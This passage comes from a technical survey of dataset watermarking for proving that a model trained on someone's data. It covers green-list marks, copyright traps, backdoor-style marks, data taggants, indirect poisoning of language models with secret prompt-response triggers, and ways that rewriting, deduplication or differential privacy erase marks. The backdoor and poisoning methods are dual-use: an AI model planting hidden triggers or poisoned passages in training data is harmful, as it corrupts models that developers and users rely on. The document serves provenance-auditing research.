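Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured how much marked text a model has to train on before reading mode detects the green-list bias. They used 1,500 documents about invented events, so that no other training text described them, and paraphrased the documents with δ at 4. They divided the documents into 2, 4, 8 or 16 groups, each with its own key, and mixed some of the groups into ordinary web text. They fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 131 million tokens, repeating the marked documents 1 to 16 times. For each marked model, they also trained a clean one on the original versions of the same documents.

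The table gives the AUC, here the chance that the test scores a marked model above a clean one.

| Documents per key | 1 pass | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 375 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| About 188 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| About 94 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After one pass, the test did little better than guessing in the lower three rows. The figures in the first row are less reliable because each comes from two marked models and two clean ones.

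In four combinations in the table, the model trains on about 1.1 million tokens under each key. The p-value was 0.39 with 750 documents repeated twice, 0.05 with 375 repeated four times, about 1 in 6 million with 188 repeated eight times, and about 10⁻²¹ with 94 repeated 16 times. If the evidence added up token by token, as in the formula for z, these results would be similar. The model seems to absorb the bias mainly by memorising particular passages, which takes repetition. A large archive used once may therefore leave less of a trace than a small one used many times.

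Kirchenbauer and colleagues then trained models on 10 billion tokens, using two keys and 1 to 16 passes through the marked documents. Some runs started from the finished Qwen3 model and others from scratch. They scored each document both alone and packed together with the same neighbours as in training.

| Passes | Finished model, scored alone | Finished model, packed | From scratch, scored alone | From scratch, packed |
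|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.15 to 0.40 | 0.0002 to 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.0008 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.000002 | 0.0005 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 10⁻³⁴ | 10⁻³¹ | 10⁻²²⁹ |

The entries are p-values. The first row covers four runs that inserted the documents at different points in training, and the others cover runs that inserted them at regular intervals. A single pass was not enough for detection in either kind of model. Even with the packed value of 0.0002, the test did not separate every marked model from every clean one. Sixteen passes were enough for clear detection in models trained from scratch, with the marked text making up less than 0.08% of the total. Each schedule had only two marked and two clean models for each starting point, so these runs can show a trend but are too few to measure the test's power.

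In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' loss-based tests, a fine-tuning document had only about a 60% chance of ranking above an unseen one after one pass, but groups of the two kinds of document were still easy to tell apart. This may explain why STAMP and SPECTRA detected text that a model had trained on only once. Both methods compare how well the model predicts exact wording, while the reading-mode test records only whether the model's first choice of token is green. STAMP comes closest to combining the sensitivity of a loss test with a random draw, provided the owner corrects its t-test.

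### Keys that score high on clean models

When Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier work, they found signs that the model, the documents and the key can interact in ways that invalidate the formula for z. They replaced the formula with a test that ranks the key's score against the scores of 999,999 other random keys. P-values below one in a million, including the smallest in the tables, come from fitting a normal curve to the other keys' scores.

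The rank test needs more care here than with a random number in an article, because the text shown to the model contains the mark. If a marked phrase appears twice in an article, a clean model may copy the green word that followed it the first time. Counting each context once is meant to limit this. When the researchers combined the results for clean models over many keys, the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

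One of the two keys in the smallest design nevertheless kept scoring high on clean models that started from the finished Qwen3. This can happen even when the rank test is valid, because the test only limits the chance of drawing such a key. Once the owner has drawn one and published the articles, the key may score high on every model built from the same starting point. A publisher that accused ten developers who had all fine-tuned Qwen3 could be wrong about all ten for the same reason. The models trained from scratch showed little sign of this problem.

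Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that owners test candidate keys on clean models and choose one that scores low. Owners would then have to select the comparison keys the same way. Otherwise, they would be ranking a key chosen for its low scores against ordinary keys, and the test would lose power.

### Does packing misalign the detector?

Developers join documents end to end and cut the result into chunks of equal length, 4,096 tokens in these experiments. A model's predictions depend on everything earlier in the chunk, so an article tested alone has a different context than it had in training. In the models trained from scratch with eight passes, this difference raised the p-value from 10⁻³⁰ to 0.0005.

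The loss from packing resembles what StirMark did to the chapel photograph, because in both cases a detector that restored the original arrangement would recover much of the signal. Bending the photograph made the detector read the wrong coefficients. Packing instead changes the model's predictions. It leaves the green lists unchanged, since each list depends only on the two preceding tokens.

The remedy is also harder to apply. The owner of a photograph can line up the suspect copy with the original, but a publisher doesn't know which documents came before its articles in the second developer's chunks, and those documents may belong to someone else. The publisher could test each article with several different texts placed before it, but every attempt would count as another test. If a court made the developer disclose the order of its training data, the publisher could rebuild the chunks,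 but the same disclosure would show directly whether the articles were there.

### Other people's keys

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' null hypothesis assumes that the suspect model did not train on text watermarked with the owner's key or anyone else's. They call this assumption strong but plausible if there are enough possible private keys. The assumption is becoming harder to defend because AI providers now watermark their own output. According to *Leave No TRACE*, SynthID-Text already runs in production systems. People post text from such systems on the web, developers collect it for training, and a model trained on enough of it may become biased towards the provider's key.

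A rank test needs only the weaker assumption that the publisher drew its key independently of the model. A provider's key may fit the model very well, but the publisher is no more likely to have drawn that key than any other. As with Wei and colleagues' lookalike letters, other people's marks can reduce the test's power but do not make false accusations more likely.

Independence fails if two publishers use the same marking software and both keep the default key. It also fails if a publisher has a commercial assistant rewrite its articles and relies on the provider's watermark. Every customer's text then carries the same mark, so a positive test shows only that the model trained on something the assistant wrote.

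## Marks that teach a model a secret response

An owner can also shape data so that a model trained on it responds to a secret input in a way that only the owner expects, but handles ordinary inputs normally. The evidence is the model's responses to a few inputs that nobody else is likely to send. With a planted random string, the owner instead checks whether the model predicts that string unusually well, and with green-list marking, the owner adds up a slight bias over many ordinary predictions.

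### Patches on pictures

The early versions borrowed from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants training examples that make a model misbehave whenever a chosen pattern appears. *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (2020) proposed using the same effect to protect image collections that anyone can download but that are licensed only for research and teaching. In the simplest design, the owner adds a small patch to some pictures and labels them all "dog", whatever they show. A classifier trained on the collection learns to label pictures with the patch "dog". The owner later sends a suspect model pairs of pictures that differ only in the patch, and tests whether the patch changes the answers.

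Anyone who checks the labels may notice a cat labelled "dog", so in clean-label versions the owner puts the patch only on pictures of dogs. Li, Bai and colleagues (2022) explain in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* that this makes the trigger harder to learn, because the pictures' genuine features interfere.

They also warned that anyone who discovers the patch can make every model trained on the collection answer "dog" on demand. To prevent this, they give the patched pictures random labels, so that the patch makes the answer unpredictable. An outsider can then still disrupt the model's answers but can no longer choose them. Random labels also weaken the evidence, because a poor classifier may answer erratically without having trained on the collection, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Unshaken by Weak Embedding*.

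### Data taggants

In *Data Taggants*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) also object to the statistical tests for backdoor marks. The tests assume that a patch will hardly affect a clean model's answers, but nobody has proved this. A patch might, for instance, cover the part of the picture that a clean model relies on.

Their own mark, which they developed partly at Meta, uses secret keys, each an image of random noise paired with a randomly chosen class. The owner never adds the keys to the collection. Instead, the owner makes small changes to some ordinary pictures, leaving their labels correct, so that training on them shifts a model's parameters in roughly the same direction as training on the keys would.

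To test a model, the owner submits each noise image and checks whether the secret class is among the model's ten best guesses. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the owner drew each secret class at random, so the chance of a match is 10 in 1,000, or 1%, for any clean model. With ten keys, the probability of at least m matches is

p = Σ C(10, z) × 0.01^z × 0.99^(10−z), summed from z = m to 10

where C(10, z) is the number of ways to choose z keys out of ten. Eight matches give a p-value of about 4 in 10¹⁵.

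Bouaziz and colleagues marked 0.1% of ImageNet, about 1,300 pictures, and trained four classifiers on the collection. The classifiers matched 8.75 of ten keys on average. The published p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰ combines all four results, so an owner who tests one developer's model should expect a p-value closer to the earlier one given above. The test failed with a tenth as many marked pictures.

The researchers slightly weakened the guarantee by drawing 20 keys and keeping the ten that their marking procedure handled best. If the procedure works better with classes that an ordinary classifier would assign to the noise anyway, a clean model's chance of a match is above 1%.

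In that experiment, the owner prepared the marks with the same type of network and training recipe that the developer used. The results were much weaker when the two used different families of network and different recipes. With marks prepared on a small ResNet, vision transformers matched about one key in ten. A clean model would match that many by luck about 10% of the time.

Bouaziz and colleagues call the mark harmless for two reasons. Classifiers were about equally accurate with and without it, although they acknowledge a slight loss in some results. And because the keys are noise, the mark doesn't create a patch that someone could add to a photograph to change the classifier's answer.

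### A secret that never appears in the corpus

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to language models, calling it indirect data poisoning. The secret is a prompt of 256 random tokens and a response of one to ten random tokens. The owner keeps both out of the corpus and instead adds passages optimised so that training on them affects the model's parameters much as training on the secret would. Some developers stop their models from reciting training text, which would block an ordinary canary but not this response, because it is not in the training text.

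The owner enters the prompt and checks, one position at a time, whether the next token of the response is among the model's 20 most likely tokens, so the interface has to list those tokens. The models in the experiments had a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, so a clean model has a 0.04% chance of a match at each position. Four secrets with five-token responses give 20 positions, and a clean model would match at ten of them less than once in 10²⁸ tests.

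A test on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 10 billion tokens, gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵, even though the optimised passages made up less than 0.005% of the training text. Larger models learned the secrets better. In one comparison, the share of response tokens that matched rose from 20% at 135 million parameters to 80% at 360 million and 100% at 1.4 billion.

The number of planted tokens seemed to matter more than their share of the corpus. When the researchers enlarged the corpus from 5 billion to 20 billion tokens without adding planted text, the share of matches fell only from 25% to 20%. The planted text, about 150,000 tokens, would add just 1.5% to the publisher's ten million. But a ten-trillion-token corpus is 500 times the size of the largest one tested.

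The planted passages are also easy to find because they read as jumbled words. A standard quality filter classified every one as low quality, and a publisher could hardly deliver them to a licensee as news articles. The researchers left better disguises to future work. The statistical guarantee also requires the owner to know how the suspect model splits text into tokens.

### DIP and the proportions of an answer

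Wang and colleagues presented their own method, DIP, at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. It uses visible triggers again, but the owner labels 20% of the triggered pictures as one class and 80% as another. A model trained on them should give the two answers in roughly those proportions. Many cleaning tools look for a trigger tied to one fixed answer, so the split makes the mark harder to find. A second version leaves the model's first choice alone and raises only the probability of a chosen runner-up, so the owner can test for it only through an interface that returns probabilities.

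The main version needs only the model's answers, usually to 100 triggered pictures. Verification has two steps:

1. The owner tests whether the answers fall in the two chosen classes more often than chance would explain.
2. The owner tests whether the proportions of the answers resemble the planned split.

The owner then takes the smaller of the two p-values and accuses the developer if it is below 0.05. Either test can wrongly flag a clean model, so the false-positive rate could be as high as 10% even if each test is sound. Halving the threshold would correct this. Wang and colleagues found no false positives when they tested clean models or used the wrong trigger, but they tried only a few combinations, and neither step bounds the error by drawing the mark at random.

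Across four image collections and five text collections, models trained on data with 1% marked gave the intended response to an average of 89.4% of triggered inputs. For text generation with the language model GPT-2, only the second step detected the mark, and it still did so when 0.4% of the data was marked. If the publisher's articles made up a tenth of a fine-tuning set, the publisher could reach 0.4% by marking 4% of them. It could not get near 0.4% of a large pretraining corpus.

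Wang and colleagues then tested the mark against people trying to remove it, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.

- **Cleaning:** One tool recognised 58% of the collections marked with an ordinary one-answer trigger but only 4% of those marked with the main version of DIP. A second tool recognised none of the DIP collections. A third, which ranks individual pictures by suspicion, had an AUC of 0.87 for the ordinary trigger but only 0.59 for DIP.
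- **Robust training:** Four training methods that limit the influence of unusual examples left the main version with success rates between 73% and 92%. Every p-value stayed below 0.05.
- **Collusion:** A data broker cleaned the collection and the developer then used robust training. On average, the models still gave the intended response to 90% of triggered pictures. When the broker instead told the developer which classes the mark used, the figure was 95%.

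Three of the four robust training methods also lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 7 percentage points, from 88.4%. The value constraint therefore gives the owner some protection, since a developer that suppresses the mark this way gets a worse model. But the results depend on the trigger. When the researchers replaced a visible pattern with a subtle warping of the picture, only 22% of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures produced the intended response, and the main version failed to detect training.

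### Marking one passage

DIP needs a noticeable share of the training data. *SLIM* (Wu and Cao, 2026) presents a mark for someone who contributes only a few documents, such as a handful of posts. The owner takes one passage and has a language model reword its opening many times, giving each version a different continuation. A model trained on all the versions learns that many different continuations can follow the same meaning, so its output becomes unusually erratic when it continues that opening.

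To test for this effect, the owner enters the original opening 60 times and measures how similar the first three words of the continuations are. The owner then does the same with the opening shortened by three words, which should lie outside the affected spot, and compares the two similarities. The interface only has to return text and vary its answers between requests.

In one version of the test, the owner also runs the unmarked base model for comparison. This version separated marked from unmarked passages with 16 variants of a single abstract among 500,000 scientific abstracts. The other version compares the passage with 60 unmarked ones. With 64 variants, all three marked passages that Wu and Cao tried stood out by more than two standard deviations.

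Neither version offers the guarantee of a rank test, because the owner does not draw at random from a known set of alternatives. The test statistic also exaggerates the evidence, because the 1,770 pairs formed from sixty continuations overlap and so are not independent. Wu and Cao set the threshold by comparison with unmarked passages instead of reading the statistic as an ordinary p-value. The method suits casual posts better than news, since a news publisher would have to release dozens of versions of a story with invented endings.

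### Invisible cues and replies

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) marks documents with Unicode characters that take up no space on the screen, so the visible text stays the same. The owner inserts one sequence of these characters as a cue and another as a reply, in alternate stretches of each document. After fine-tuning, the owner prompts the model with a stretch containing the cue and checks whether the invisible reply appears in the answer. The reply is in the training data, so this mark is partly a memorised string, but the owner can test for it without access to the model's probabilities. The interface only has to preserve the invisible characters in prompts and answers, and Li and colleagues found that several public chatbots did not filter them.

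A trusted third party gives the owner a set of possible marks. The owner picks one at random, and the third party records a commitment to that choice before publication. The unused marks then serve as the alternatives in a rank test.

The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on blogs, poems and news, usually with 40 marked documents out of 1,000. They detected 29 of 30 marks. Unused marks never produced the secret response in more than 100,000 prompts, but with 99 alternatives, the proof only guarantees a false-positive rate of 1% or less. Up to 50 different marks in one training set did not weaken one another, whereas Wei and colleagues' lookalike letters interfered with one another.

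These experiments used adapters, small sets of extra parameters that a developer trains while leaving the original model fixed. Li and colleagues do not claim the method works for pretraining. A developer that knows about the mark can delete it by stripping invisible characters.

### Altering someone else's model

Every dataset watermark slightly changes the models trained on it, but a backdoor mark deliberately teaches them an error. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) notes that the developer is typically unaware of the mark. *X-Mark* (2026) protects medical image collections, and its test relies on the suspect model misclassifying marked images. A model that a hospital trained on a properly licensed copy would have the same fault, and the consequences could be serious.

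Wang and colleagues reply that harmlessness is desirable but not essential. They argue that a developer that trained without permission deserves no protection, and that one with permission is very unlikely to encounter the trigger by accident. They also say that a malicious supplier could plant a better-hidden backdoor anyway. The first argument fits poorly with their own scenario, in which a dishonest broker sells the data to a developer that paid for it and did nothing wrong. The second developer in the running example might also have bought the articles in good faith. Their reply also overlooks outsiders, who could discover a trigger and exploit it.

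Researchers have mostly checked for harm by measuring performance on ordinary tasks.

| Mark | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data taggants | Accuracy on ImageNet | 64.2% with and without the mark |
| Indirect poisoning | Standard language benchmarks | No significant difference |
| DIP | Image accuracy | Fell by at most 0.6 percentage points |
| DIP | GPT-2's perplexity, about 40 unmarked | Rose by at most 1.4 |
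| SLIM | Three benchmarks on three models | Scores changed by less than 2 percentage points |

These checks can rule out general damage, but a model with a backdoor is supposed to perform normally until someone uses the trigger. Some of the benchmarks were also too hard to reveal much. In the indirect poisoning experiments, marked and unmarked models both scored about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, the same as guessing. A more useful check in the same study was to try ordinary prompts, random characters and other random tokens. The secret response appeared only after the secret prompt.

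A mark's effect on average accuracy matters less than what an outsider could do with its secret. Someone who learns DIP's trigger can change a model's answers to ordinary pictures, while someone who learns a taggant key or a random prompt only gets a meaningless answer to a meaningless input. *Domain Watermark* (2023) instead teaches models to correctly classify certain hard pictures that unmarked models would get wrong. These designs largely resolve the objection made on behalf of a model's users.

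The developer still has reason to object. *Winter Soldier* acknowledges that the same technique could plant harmful behaviour, and a developer that finds optimised passages in its data cannot easily tell whether they are watermarks or attacks. Even an honest developer therefore has good reason to remove them all.

A publisher can be open with its licensee by stating in the contract that the articles carry a mark and keeping only the key secret. Li, Eichler and colleagues recommend explicit consent mechanisms alongside the technical test. However, disclosure may prompt the licensee to look for the mark, and invisible characters are easy to find once someone looks. It also does not inform a developer that buys the articles from someone else and never sees the contract.

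## How training and deliberate cleaning erase marks

Developers clean text before training to save computation and improve the model, which removes some marks even if the developer doesn't know they are there. Other marks disappear only if someone deliberately removes them. The first premise of the analogy is that removing a mark destroys the value of the marked material. This holds for training only if both kinds of removal also spoil the model.

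Suppose one of the publisher's 10,000 articles carries four marks. Its web page's code contains a hidden 100-token trap sentence that also appears in every other article. Some letters in the text are lookalikes from another alphabet, one paragraph contains an invented fact, and a green-list key has biased the wording throughout.

According to *SoK Dataset Copyright Auditing in Machine Learning Systems*, robustness tests usually cover only part of a mark's path from publication to a finished model. *Watershed*, a 2026 benchmark that tests each stage separately, finds that methods vary in effectiveness from stage to stage. The evidence on what happens to the article along the way therefore comes from many different experiments.

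### From web page to finished model

The developer's software first extracts the article from its web page. The trap sentence survives if the software collects all the text in the page code, as the crawler in Meeus and colleagues' test did, but not if it keeps only what a reader would see. Software that replaces lookalike letters with ordinary ones erases the second mark without changing how the article reads. The invented fact and the biased wording survive because they are part of the visible text.

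Deduplication then removes repeated text. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) describes two common methods. One searches the corpus for exact repeats of passages at least 50 tokens long and deletes them. The makers of RefinedWeb and MADLAD-400, two large training corpora, used this method. The other compares whole documents and removes near-identical ones, as the developers of GPT-3 did. The first method would delete nearly all 10,000 copies of the trap but miss the other marks, because none of them repeats a long passage. Deduplication can still weaken the wording mark indirectly. If 30 websites republished the article, the model might train on it once instead of 30 times, and the green-list test depends on repetition.

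Quality filters discard documents in the wrong language, documents with too many special characters, and sometimes documents that another model predicts poorly. The last kind of filter threatens traps because, if strict enough to remove any, it would tend to remove the least predictable first, and those are the ones CroissantLLM memorised best. Shilov and colleagues did not test the effect of filtering, but they doubt that current filters would catch traps written to resemble human text, and argue that stricter ones would also discard useful writing.

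Next, the software splits the text into tokens. The publisher's green lists depend on the tokens its paraphraser used, and a developer whose software splits words differently will train a model to predict different units. Kirchenbauer and colleagues assume both systems split text the same way. They note that earlier work still detected the watermark without this assumption by scoring only the tokens both systems share, which leaves the publisher fewer tokens to count.

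Training itself weakens whatever remains, because the article is a tiny share of the corpus and later batches keep changing the parameters. Shilov and de Montjoye found in the 2026 version of *Mosaic Memory* that language models memorise mainly syntax (the arrangement of words) and much less of the meaning. That helps a mark in the exact wording if it reaches the model intact. Later fine-tuning does less damage, at least to marks learned late in training, such as the invented pie.

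Finally, the developer may distil the model, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. The second model is not trained on the article itself, so it can learn the trap only if the first model reproduces it, and the invented fact only if a question brings it up. The green-list bias is more likely to pass to the second model because it affects every sentence. In the radioactivity experiments, a model picked up the bias from another model's output, but that output carried the watermark at full strength. A model trained on marked articles shows the bias only faintly when it writes freely.

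The closest evidence on deliberately weakening a mark at this stage concerns embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Companies that sell embeddings can mark them to recognise a copycat model trained on them. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) reports that averaging the embeddings of several paraphrases of a text weakens the mark, and that more paraphrases weaken it further.

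### Traps whose copies differ

Shilov and colleagues vary the trap slightly each time to get around deduplication. They wrote 100 traps of 100 tokens and put ten versions of each into a public-domain book, with a different book for each trap. In nine of the ten versions, a language model had replaced some tokens with plausible alternatives. They then fine-tuned CroissantLLM on the books for one pass.

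Ten identical copies of each trap gave an AUC of 0.90 for telling trained traps from unseen ones, and a single copy gave 0.59. The table shows the results when the copies differed. The "longest shared passage" is the longest exact run of tokens that any two versions of a trap had in common, averaged over the 100 traps.

| Tokens replaced per version | AUC, random positions | Longest shared passage | AUC, evenly spread | Longest shared passage |
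|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 91 | 0.90 | 91 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 61 | 0.86 | 41 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 42 | 0.83 | 22 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 26 | 0.75 | 11 |
| 32 | 0.68 | 14 | 0.65 | 6 |

Replacing four tokens at random is not enough, because two versions still typically share a passage longer than 50 tokens. Spreading the four replacements evenly shortens the longest shared passage to about 41 tokens and lowers the AUC by only 0.04. Even with a third of the tokens replaced, the AUC stayed above the 0.59 for a single copy, so the versions still reinforced one another.

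The later study found the same effect in major language models. According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), near-duplicates with 10% of their content changed affect memorisation 60 to 80% as much as exact copies do.

Near-duplicates are also common in ordinary text, so they do not look suspicious on their own. Shilov and colleagues sampled repeated passages from the Pile and found that almost 30% had at least one near-duplicate differing in at most four of 100 tokens.

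This addresses routine deduplication well. It is weaker evidence about whether a publisher would detect the trap in a commercial model, because the books contained only 8.7 million tokens and each trap took up about 1% of its book. Shilov and colleagues also acknowledge that a motivated developer who knew about the traps might find a way to target them.

### What a trainer has to keep

A developer can shorten, rewrite or discard the articles as long as the model remains useful, because nobody needs to read the text it trained on. A film pirate, who sells the copy itself, has to keep it watchable. Leaving all 10,000 articles out of a ten-trillion-token corpus would be unlikely to noticeably affect the model's general ability.

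A developer harms the publisher if it removes the marks and still benefits from training on the articles, but not if it discards the articles without training on them. How easily it can remove the marks and keep the benefit depends on what it wants from the articles.

If a developer wants only more examples of fluent English, any competent rewriting of the corpus will do, and none of the four marks has to survive it. The attacker in *Watermarks in the Sand* has the same freedom.

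A developer that wants the facts in the articles can change the wording but has to keep the names, dates and figures. Rewriting therefore removes the green-list bias but leaves the invented fact in place. The developer could check each fact against other sources and delete any that appear nowhere else. But this could also delete the newspaper's exclusives, which at first appear nowhere else and may be why the developer wants the articles.

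When the developer wants the wording or the style itself, a mark in the wording is hardest to remove without losing what makes the text useful. A model meant to write like a particular columnist has to train on that columnist's sentences, and one meant to quote statutes needs them word for word. Such text is also hard to mark, because the publisher can't freely paraphrase a statute or a columnist.

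### Rewriting the text before training

Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, measured how much rewriting hides and what is lost by it. They imagine a court case in which the judge cannot see the training data and the accused developer may have rewritten it. They had three commercial language models rewrite each of five text collections, including scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and forum posts, keeping the meaning but changing as much of the wording as possible. They then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on either the original or a rewritten version, and ran eight membership tests using the original text.

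A harsher version removed names, numbers and dates. To measure usefulness, three AI judges graded each model's answers to questions about the material. The model scored 47.8 before any fine-tuning.

| | Original text | Rewritten | Rewritten, facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUC of the tests | 0.66 to 0.69 | 0.56 to 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Average usefulness score | 49.5 | 52.8 | 49.1 |

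Rewriting the training texts made their use much harder to detect and did not make the model less useful on average. The strongest test, set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen texts, recognised 12 to 20% of the training texts when the model had trained on the originals, and 3 to 8% when it had trained on the rewritten versions.

Removing the facts reduced the text's training value more than changing the wording did. Fine-tuning on general web pages and forum posts without their facts did not improve the model, so the developer would have gained nothing from the text. The model still improved on the other three collections. The value constraint therefore protected the facts only in some collections, and it did not protect the wording in any of them.

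The figures in the table come from fine-tuning with adapters. When Ertan and colleagues updated all the model's parameters, the tests still had an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 after rewriting. They argue that this signal is too unstable to be evidence about a single text, because rewriting shifts the scores and no fixed threshold stays reliable.

An owner with many texts can get stronger evidence by combining their scores, as with the copyright traps. By the same calculation, an AUC of 0.58 corresponds to a separation of about 0.29 standard deviations for one text and about nine for 1,000 independent texts. The owner would still need suitable comparison texts, which a random mark can supply but ordinary membership inference lacks.

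Ertan and colleagues did not plant any marks, so the effect on the publisher's article can only be inferred. Their rewriting replaced the original wording, which should remove most of a green-list bias. It kept names and numbers, so the invented fact should have survived the milder version but not the harsher one. The milder version also left headers and identifiers untouched, so a random reference number would probably have survived too.

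### Cleaning image collections

Robustness tests for dataset marks have mostly involved mild, accidental changes. *DATABench* (2025) criticises earlier work for leaving out an adversary who designs an attack to defeat the mark. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried such an attack on four marks in *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models*. They degraded and restored marked portraits, fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on them, and looked for the marks in the pictures it made. In these tests, a detection accuracy of about 50% is no better than guessing.

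| Mark | Without cleaning | After cleaning, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionShield | 99% | 98 to 100% |
| WatermarkDM | 97% | 48 to 56% |
| SIREN | 55% | 52% |
| DIAGNOSIS | 40% | 68 to 78% |

In this experiment, the method completely removed only the WatermarkDM watermark, although the study's abstract says it can completely remove dataset watermarks. DiffusionShield was unaffected, SIREN was barely detectable to begin with, and the detection rate for DIAGNOSIS went up.

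Removing WatermarkDM did little harm to the generated pictures. They scored 8 to 13% worse than without cleaning on a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, but they matched their prompts better. The trainer wanted the faces in the portraits, but the value constraint was still weak because cleaning could change the mark and leave the faces recognisable.

*DWBench* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 marks for image collections under the same conditions, ten for classifiers and 15 for image generators. Many failed without any attack. On the small pictures of CIFAR-10, seven of the ten classifier marks stopped working when the share of marked pictures fell from 1% to 0.1%. Ten of the generator marks are designed only to show whether a model trained on marked pictures, and all ten failed when 2% of the pictures were marked. The other five are designed to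 carry a longer message, and most failed even when every picture was marked.

Ren and colleagues then tested the generator marks against attacks, with every training picture marked. In two of the attacks, a model regenerated the pictures. The results for these two attacks were mixed, although Ren and colleagues call regeneration particularly destructive for most marks. Of the ten simpler marks, five remained detectable in more than 80% of pictures after each attack. Three were detectable in 40% or less after each, and the other two withstood one attack much better than the other.

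Adding a second mark to a dataset can also erase the first. When the researchers added another mark to datasets that already carried one of two backdoor triggers, most additions did little harm to detection, but one cut detection of both triggers to about chance.

The two benchmarks give conflicting results for some marks. DiffusionShield was detected almost perfectly in Wang, Sun and colleagues' experiments, but no better than chance in Ren and colleagues', even with every picture marked. SIREN did poorly in the first study but reached 98% in the second, with only a tenth of the pictures marked. The studies fine-tuned their models differently and set different limits on how visible a mark could be. An owner therefore can't rely on a single benchmark to predict whether a mark will survive a particular developer's training.

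Whether a mark survives training also depends on the kind of picture. Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning generators on paintings or photographs of faces erased several marks that had lasted in cartoons. They suggest that a generator learning detailed pictures suppresses a faint mark as noise.

### Can a mark be learnable and unnoticeable?

A model must be able to learn a mark for it to work, and a developer may be able to find whatever a model can learn, but some marks are indistinguishable from ordinary content. For example, if every article normally carries a random reference number, a publisher can secretly record one of these numbers and use it as a mark. A model can memorise the number, but no analysis of the articles can show that it is a mark.

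The same is true of the unwatermarked paraphrases that Rastogi and colleagues tested, if the publisher picks the released version at random. The published text contains no trace of the versions kept private. A developer might notice that a machine had paraphrased the articles, but not that anyone planned to use them as evidence.

A model has to memorise such marks one at a time, so each leaves only a weak signal. The publisher can combine the evidence from many articles or repeat a mark, but deduplication can detect repeated marks.

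A pattern that runs through the whole collection is easier for a model to learn, but it also makes the collection statistically different from unmarked text. If a model trained on half of the marked articles predicted the other half better because of the mark, a developer with similar unmarked articles for comparison would be able to detect the pattern from that improvement. Without the key or those articles, the developer would struggle to know what to look for.

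The strongest marks are often the easiest to see. When 10% of pictures were marked, two of the generator marks in *DWBench* were detectable more than 99% of the time, but they left visible patterns that a careful trainer could remove. FT-Shield, a much fainter mark, was detectable only 33% of the time. The trade-off isn't strict, though, since SIREN's changes were fainter still and it was detectable 98% of the time.

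The problem is harder for someone who contributes only a few texts. Wu and Cao argue that earlier marks lose stealth, robustness or the ability to be verified when the owner can alter only one or a few passages.

### The cost of treating everything

Rewriting can erase even a perfectly hidden mark, because the developer does not have to find it first. But a developer that can't tell which articles are marked has to rewrite them all. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, rewriting a ten-trillion-token corpus would cost ten million dollars, while rewriting only the publisher's ten million tokens would cost ten dollars. Cost therefore protects a mark scattered through a pretraining corpus much better than one in a known set of articles chosen for fine-tuning.

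Even a cost of ten million dollars may not deter a large developer. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running one takes about two for each token it reads or writes. A developer that rewrote its whole corpus with a model a tenth the size of the one it was training would add about 7% to the training computation. Errors introduced by the rewriting may be a stronger deterrent, since nobody could check trillions of rewritten tokens the way authors checked STAMP's paraphrased abstracts.

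Some evidence suggests that developers have not rewritten all of their training text. beSpacific's *AIs can generate near-verbatim copies of novels from training data* quotes an Ars Technica report that people can prompt leading models to produce almost exact copies of bestselling novels. The models could hardly do this if they had trained only on paraphrases. But bestsellers are among the most copied texts, so this is weak evidence about how developers treat a news article that appears once.

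Because larger models need fewer copies to memorise a text, a developer that deletes most copies of a mark may still leave enough for a very large model to learn.

### Training with differential privacy

A developer can also leave the articles unchanged and use differential privacy to limit what the model learns from each one. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any training outcome only slightly. The usual method caps each training example's influence on the parameters and adds random noise. Ren and colleagues' toolkit includes differential privacy among the ways a developer might evade a dataset mark.

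Two numbers, ε and δ, set the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving more privacy. The guarantee covers every possible test of the finished model, including the publisher's. If one article counts as one record and only that article carries the mark, then

power ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε at 1, δ close to zero and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, no detector could find the mark more than 0.27% of the time.

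The limit loosens quickly when more articles carry the same mark. For m marked articles, e^ε becomes e^(mε), and δ also grows. With seven articles, the formula allows a power of 100%, so it gives no useful limit for a mark in all 10,000. The noise may still weaken such a mark, but to guarantee that, the developer would have to treat the publisher's whole archive as a single record. This would require far more noise or a much tighter cap on what the model learns from the archive.

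Ertan and colleagues note that privacy-protecting methods usually make models noticeably less useful, need careful tuning, and often work poorly with large models.

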